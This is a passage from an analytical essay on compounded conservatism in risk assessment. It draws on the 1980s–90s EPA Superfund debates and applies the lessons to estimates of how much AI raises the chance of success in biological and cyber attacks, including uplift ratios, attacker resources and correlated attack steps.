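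This would be manageable. Each human expert in SaferAI's study gave 50 estimates, covering ten inputs at five levels of AI. Estimating ten inputs for four attackers, with and without AI, would require 80 (author's arithmetic). Repeating the exercise for phishing would show whether the pattern depends on the method.

Even this test would not separate money from skill, because RAND's levels raise staff, expertise, time and budget together. Experts would also have to consider mixed profiles, such as an amateur with $1 million or ten professionals with $1,000. Researchers could test part of this directly by giving beginners and professionals the same AI agent and practice network, with either a small or a large computing budget. If beginners with the large budget did as well as professionals with the small one, that would be evidence that money can replace skill for that kind of break-in.

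## What happens when cautious assumptions are multiplied

Risk models for biology and hacking multiply several uncertain inputs, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. A cautious modeller may set every input somewhat too high. These overestimates multiply too, so the final figure can be far above any realistic worst case. Risk analysts call this *compounded conservatism*. They argued about it at length in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, over cancer risks from pollution and hazardous waste.

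### Hazardous waste and the reasonable maximum

Under the Superfund programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides which waste sites need cleaning and how thoroughly. It estimates the risk to a person with the "reasonable maximum exposure", which is higher than most people's but still possible. The estimate combines each chemical's concentration and toxicity with how much water the person drinks and how many years they live at the site.

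The EPA aimed for a cancer risk of between one in a million and one in 10,000 after a clean-up, and wanted no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed to face a risk above its goal. A suitable estimate would therefore describe someone at about the 90th to 95th percentile of risk. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that the EPA's own guidance combined so many cautious values that it overshot this target, and clean-ups protected people far more than the agency's policy required.

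Congress's audit office viewed the guidance more favourably. In *Risk Assessment Process and Issues*, Hembra (1993) told a Senate subcommittee that the guidance used average values for chemical concentration and body weight, and high values for water consumption and length of residence. Hembra called the result "conservative, but not extreme", though the office had not checked whether EPA staff followed the guidance.

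A single assumption could also decide the outcome. At a metal-treating site in Michigan, the EPA found a future risk if people lived there and drank the groundwater, but no significant risk if the land stayed industrial. The EPA chose the industrial assumption and required only monitoring and land-use restrictions, and the state objected.

*The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997) quotes an example from the judge Stephen Breyer. A company went to court over the last stage of a clean-up in New Hampshire, which would cost $9.3 million. The soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts on 70 days a year, and the extra work would have raised this to 245 days. But the site was a swamp where no children played, and nobody was likely to build there.

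Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) showed in *The Perils of Prudence* that modestly cautious assumptions can multiply into a large overestimate. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor uses twice the expected value of each, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. For one dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two alternatives for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

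Nichols and Zeckhauser worried most that cautious estimates would distort priorities. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks 2.5 times as dangerous as A (author's arithmetic). If regulators ban B and people switch to A, the cautious estimates have increased the harm.

Nichols and Zeckhauser's real example was the EPA's 1985 restriction of lead in petrol. Critics feared that less lead would mean more benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated benzene's risk from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the ordinary concentration, but counted lead's effects only at or near existing levels. Its estimate of deaths from lead covered only white men aged 40 to 59. Lead's estimated harm was still so much greater than benzene's that the EPA made the right choice, but they did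 not expect regulators to always be so lucky.

### Measuring the overstatement

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes the effect in terms of percentiles. If a modeller sets each of several independent inputs at its 95th percentile, their product lies above the 95th percentile of possible results. How far above depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen.

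*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares this measure with a ratio, F. When the inputs are set to their 95th percentiles, F is the modeller's estimate divided by the true 95th percentile of the result. An F of 10 means the estimate is ten times as high as the modeller probably intended.

Both papers work through the case of *lognormal* inputs, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. They are never negative and are occasionally very large. Suppose there are n independent inputs, and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of σ, a measure of its spread.

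1. The 95th percentile of each input is 1.645σ above its median on the logarithmic scale.
2. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the cautious product is 1.645nσ above the median product.
3. Independent errors partly cancel, so the product's own spread is only σ√n.
4. The cautious product is therefore 1.645√n standard deviations above the median.

In symbols, where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations:

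percentile reached = Φ(1.645√n)

F = exp[1.645σ(n − √n)]

The next table gives results for a spread of 1, so the 95th percentile of each input is about five times its median (author's arithmetic).

| Inputs set at their 95th percentile | Percentile reached | Compared with the median | Compared with the true 95th percentile (F) | Compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5 times | 1 | 3 times |
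| 2 | 99.0% | 27 times | 2.6 | 10 times |
| 3 | 99.8% | 139 times | 8 | 31 times |
| 4 | 99.95% | 720 times | 27 | 97 times |

The spread affects F but not the percentile. With four inputs and a spread of 0.25, the estimate still reaches the 99.95th percentile but is only 2.3 times the true 95th percentile (author's arithmetic). An estimate at an extreme percentile is therefore not always a large exaggeration.

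Cautious assumptions also compound less when the inputs rise and fall together. If the logarithms of the four inputs have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the estimate falls to the 98th percentile and F falls from 27 to 4. If they are perfectly correlated, F is 1 (author's arithmetic).

In a staff paper, the EPA (2004) accepted that caution compounds in this way when all the inputs vary equally, but said that they rarely do. At waste sites, chemical concentrations can vary a thousandfold, while most people's breathing rates are within 25% of the average. The percentile of the result then depends mostly on the value chosen for concentration.

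The next table tests this reply with four lognormal inputs (author's arithmetic). In the middle column, one input has a spread of 2 and the other three have spreads of 0.2. In the last column, all four have a spread of 1.

| Values chosen | Percentile reached, one very variable input | Percentile reached, equal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All four at the 95th percentile | 98% | 99.95% |
| One at its mean (the most variable, if they differ), three at the 95th percentile | 93% | 99.7% |
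| One at the 95th percentile (the most variable, if they differ), three at their means | 95% | 94% |

The EPA's approach resembles the middle row. It works well if concentration varies far more than the other inputs, but overshoots badly if they all vary about equally. Both the EPA and its critics could therefore be right about different sites.

In Righetti's biological model, the yearly risk from graduates depends on five uncertain inputs, each with a 90% interval whose top is between 4 and 100 times its bottom. If the inputs are lognormal and independent, setting all five to the top of their intervals would give a yearly risk at the 99.95th percentile, about 26 times the true 95th percentile (author's arithmetic). Righetti avoided this by drawing random values from the ranges.

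Adding cautious estimates exaggerates the result much less than multiplying them. The EPA cites a 1997 study by Cogliano, who added cautious estimates for several carcinogens and found that the totals could differ from central estimates by a factor of two to five. An assessor who adds up the risk from several types of attacker can therefore be somewhat cautious in the total for each type, but much less so in the inputs multiplied to produce it.

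### The defence of caution

In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* (1989), risk analyst Adam Finkel agreed with critics that if five estimates each have a 5% chance of being too low, their product has a much smaller chance of being too low. But Finkel thought the critics confused how unlikely high values are with how much they matter. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, a few very high readings raised the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, to about 10 units, which only about one home in five exceeded.

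The EPA's staff paper has a more extreme example. Of 100 soil samples, 97 contain one part per million of a pollutant, and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is one part per million, but the mean is about 19 (the paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 1.947). A modeller who used the 95th percentile would badly underestimate the average.

Finkel developed the argument in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a 1994 National Academies report on the EPA's methods. Finkel points out that as an input becomes more uncertain, its mean rises relative to its median. If every input's mean exceeds its 95th percentile, each additional input set at its 95th percentile lowers the product relative to the true mean.

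This is correct, but for lognormal inputs it holds only when the spread is above about 3.3, where the 95th percentile is more than 200 times the median (author's arithmetic). Intent, the most uncertain input to the graduates' yearly risk in Righetti's model, has a spread of only about 1.4. Its 95th percentile is almost four times its mean, so Finkel's argument does not justify setting all the inputs in such a model high.

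The argument is a better objection to multiplying "best guesses". If four inputs each have a spread of 1, multiplying their medians gives only about one-seventh of the mean (author's arithmetic). Multiplying their most likely values would underestimate expected harm even more.

Like those who favour assuming a well-resourced attacker, Finkel argued that underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. A traveller would rather arrive at the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late, so it makes sense to allow for a long queue at the ticket desk. Similarly, the public might rather spend too much on a clean-up than accept too many deaths. The EPA's estimates also left out some risks, such as inhaling chemicals from hot shower water, and caution elsewhere could partly make up for them.

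The National Academies appendix recommends that, when scientists disagree about which theory or model is right, the EPA use the most cautious one that experts find plausible. For numbers within that model, it recommends describing the whole range of uncertainty and then choosing openly how cautious to be, rather than setting every number high.

Other committee members replied in *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, a National Academies appendix printed beside Finkel's. They wanted assessors to calculate central estimates from the best available science, without adding what these members saw as value judgements. As Finkel describes their position, decision-makers could then add a margin of safety. The committee could not agree, so it recommended neither principle.

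Officials can't judge how cautious an estimate is if assessors have hidden the caution in a dozen inputs. But a central estimate also contains a value judgement, because choosing the median over the mean gives less weight to rare disasters.

### Richer attackers and smaller uplift ratios

In pollution models, a more cautious value normally raises the estimated risk. Assuming a richer attacker in an AI assessment raises the estimated chance of success but lowers the uplift ratio, as the ten-step example showed.

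The next table combines such assumptions. It starts with the weakest attacker from that example and adds more money, more skill and more time, each of which halves the attacker's failure rate per step (author's arithmetic). The AI system still removes 40% of failures.

| Assumed attacker | Whole attack without AI | Whole attack with AI | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary means | 0.1% | 2.8% | 29 | 2.7 points |
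| More money | 5.6% | 20% | 3.5 | 14 points |
| More money and skill | 26% | 46% | 1.7 | 20 points |
| More money, skill and time | 52% | 68% | 1.3 | 16 points |

With all three assumptions, the attack is 24 times as likely to succeed with AI as it was for the ordinary attacker, but the uplift ratio has fallen from 29 to 1.3. A regulator who requires safeguards when AI makes success at least five times as likely would stop requiring them after the first cautious assumption. The absolute uplift rises and then falls, so it doesn't show a steady increase in danger either.

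Cautious assumptions about other inputs have a different effect. If the AI system removes 60% of failures instead of 40%, the ordinary attacker's uplift ratio rises from 29 to 110, but the best-equipped attacker's rises only from 1.3 to 1.5 (author's arithmetic). A developer who makes cautious assumptions about both the AI system and the attacker could therefore report a small ratio.

| More cautious assumption | Success with AI | Uplift ratio | Marginal risk |
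|---|---|---|---|
| A richer attacker | Rises | Falls towards 1 | Rises, then falls |
| A more helpful AI system | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Weaker tools in the baseline | No change | Rises | Rises |
| More attackers, or more damage per success | No change | No change | Rises in proportion |

An assumption that is conservative for one result in these assessments may therefore not be conservative for another, so an evaluator who uses the word has to specify which result the assumption makes worse. The problem Nichols and Zeckhauser described can also arise here, because a developer who compares a model tested with students to one tested with a funded team may rank the more dangerous model as the less dangerous one.

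### Steps that the same people pass

Multiplying can also make an estimate too low. Righetti gives an example with 14 steps, in which a 3% chance of error at each step leaves a 65% chance of completing them all. With a 20% chance of error at each step, the chance of completing them all falls to 4.4% (author's arithmetic). This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but people who pass one hard step are usually more skilled than average and so more likely to pass the next.

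Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of the 14 steps 97% of the time, while the other half pass each step 63% of the time. The average pass rate on the first step is 80%. After seven steps, about 95% of the remaining attackers are skilled, so the average pass rate on the eighth step rises to 95% (author's arithmetic). The next table includes an AI system that again removes 40% of failures.

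| Calculation | Whole attack without AI | Whole attack with AI | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled half | 65% | 78% | 1.2 | 12 points |
| Unskilled half | 0.2% | 3% | 19 | 2.8 points |
| Correct average of both halves | 33% | 40% | 1.2 | 7.5 points |
| Average chance per step, multiplied 14 times | 4.4% | 17% | 3.8 | 12 points |

Treating the steps as independent makes success without AI look about seven times less likely than it is. It also raises the uplift ratio from 1.2 to 3.8 (author's arithmetic), because it replaces skilled attackers, who hardly need AI, with imaginary average ones. A modeller who ignores differences in skill can therefore underestimate the danger and overestimate how much of it comes from AI.

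Righetti's suggested allowance for this, raising graduates' operational success from 26% to 50%, would nearly double their yearly risk (author's arithmetic).

SaferAI's experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, which should also help. But the estimates are right only if they picture attackers who have passed every earlier step. If they accounted only for the step immediately before, they would put the chance of completing the attack in the example at about 8% instead of the correct 33% (author's arithmetic).

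Cautious inputs raise the estimated chance of success, while assuming that steps are independent lowers it, so a model with both errors could produce a sensible estimate by accident. The estimate would probably become wrong if someone corrected only one error or changed the number of steps. For example, dividing one stage into three can lower the estimate even though the attack is no harder.

### Choosing where to be cautious

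One remedy is to replace fixed cautious values with full ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation. The National Research Council's *Environmental Cleanup at Navy Facilities* (1999) describes a study by Maxwell and colleagues that tested this on a hypothetical plume of solvent near 36 wells, simulating 400 patterns of groundwater flow and 7,500 types of people. Using fixed 95th-percentile exposure values greatly overstated the cancer risk, while ignoring the uncertainty about groundwater understated it. The Council's committee preferred a formal analysis of uncertainty to cautious clean-up goals.

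Such an analysis can also show that an official estimate is too low. In one of Finkel's examples, the EPA had cut its estimate of a solvent's potency to one-ninth of its earlier value. Researchers who analysed the uncertainty found that a true 95th-percentile estimate might have been 50% higher than the earlier value.

However, a simulation needs good information about the ranges. Hembra reported that Superfund staff seldom used Monte Carlo methods because they lacked the data and the training. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, acknowledge that the necessary distributions are often unavailable. In AI assessments, experts mostly have to guess them. If four inputs have a true spread of 1.5 but the experts assume 1, the calculated 95th percentile will be about a fifth of the true one (author's arithmetic).

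Another remedy is to estimate the risk without deliberate caution and then add one stated margin. Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that officials start from the expected value. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000, the expected risk is about two in 100,000. Officials who especially want to prevent cancer can then spend more per case prevented without exaggerating the expected number of cases.

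This makes the caution visible, but Finkel objected that a standard margin would protect people well in some cases and badly in others. For example, with four lognormal inputs, ten times the median is above the 99.999th percentile if each input has a spread of 0.25, but only at about the 87th if each has a spread of 1 (author's arithmetic). Defining the margin as a percentile of the final result would avoid this problem, but modellers would then need the distributions after all.

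The simplest remedy is to use cautious values only for the few inputs that matter most and have the least evidence. When assessors have neither exposure data nor a simulation, EPA guidance from 1992 recommends high values for one or more of the most sensitive inputs and averages for the rest. In Righetti's model, intent is the obvious input to set high. If the inputs are lognormal and independent, setting intent at its 95th percentile and the other four inputs at their means puts the graduates' yearly risk at almost exactly the 95th percentile of possible results (author's arithmetic), so this estimate needs no other cautious input.

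This remedy works for inputs such as intent and damage, where a higher value always means a higher risk, but not for the attacker's resources, which raise both success rates. For resources, an assessor can calculate the result separately for each type of attacker and add a margin only after combining the results.

A cautious value also needs a rule for replacing it. Finkel proposed that the EPA switch to a less cautious model only when the evidence is persuasive and knowledgeable scientists generally agree. In Finkel's view, scientists already put more effort into testing whether risks are lower than assumed than into testing whether they are higher, so an advantage of starting with cautious values is that they attract more of the evidence that could correct them. AI developers have a similar incentive to pay for trials that might show their safeguards are unnecessary. But this works only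 for inputs that trials can measure, and trials can't measure intent.

Assessors can also compare their results with experience. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a British guide for the nuclear industry, warns that excessive caution is fairly common. One sign of it is an assessment that finds many shortfalls at a plant when a valid assessment of a similar or more hazardous plant found few or none. Righetti's intent figures imply far more attempts than START has recorded, so they may also be too cautious.
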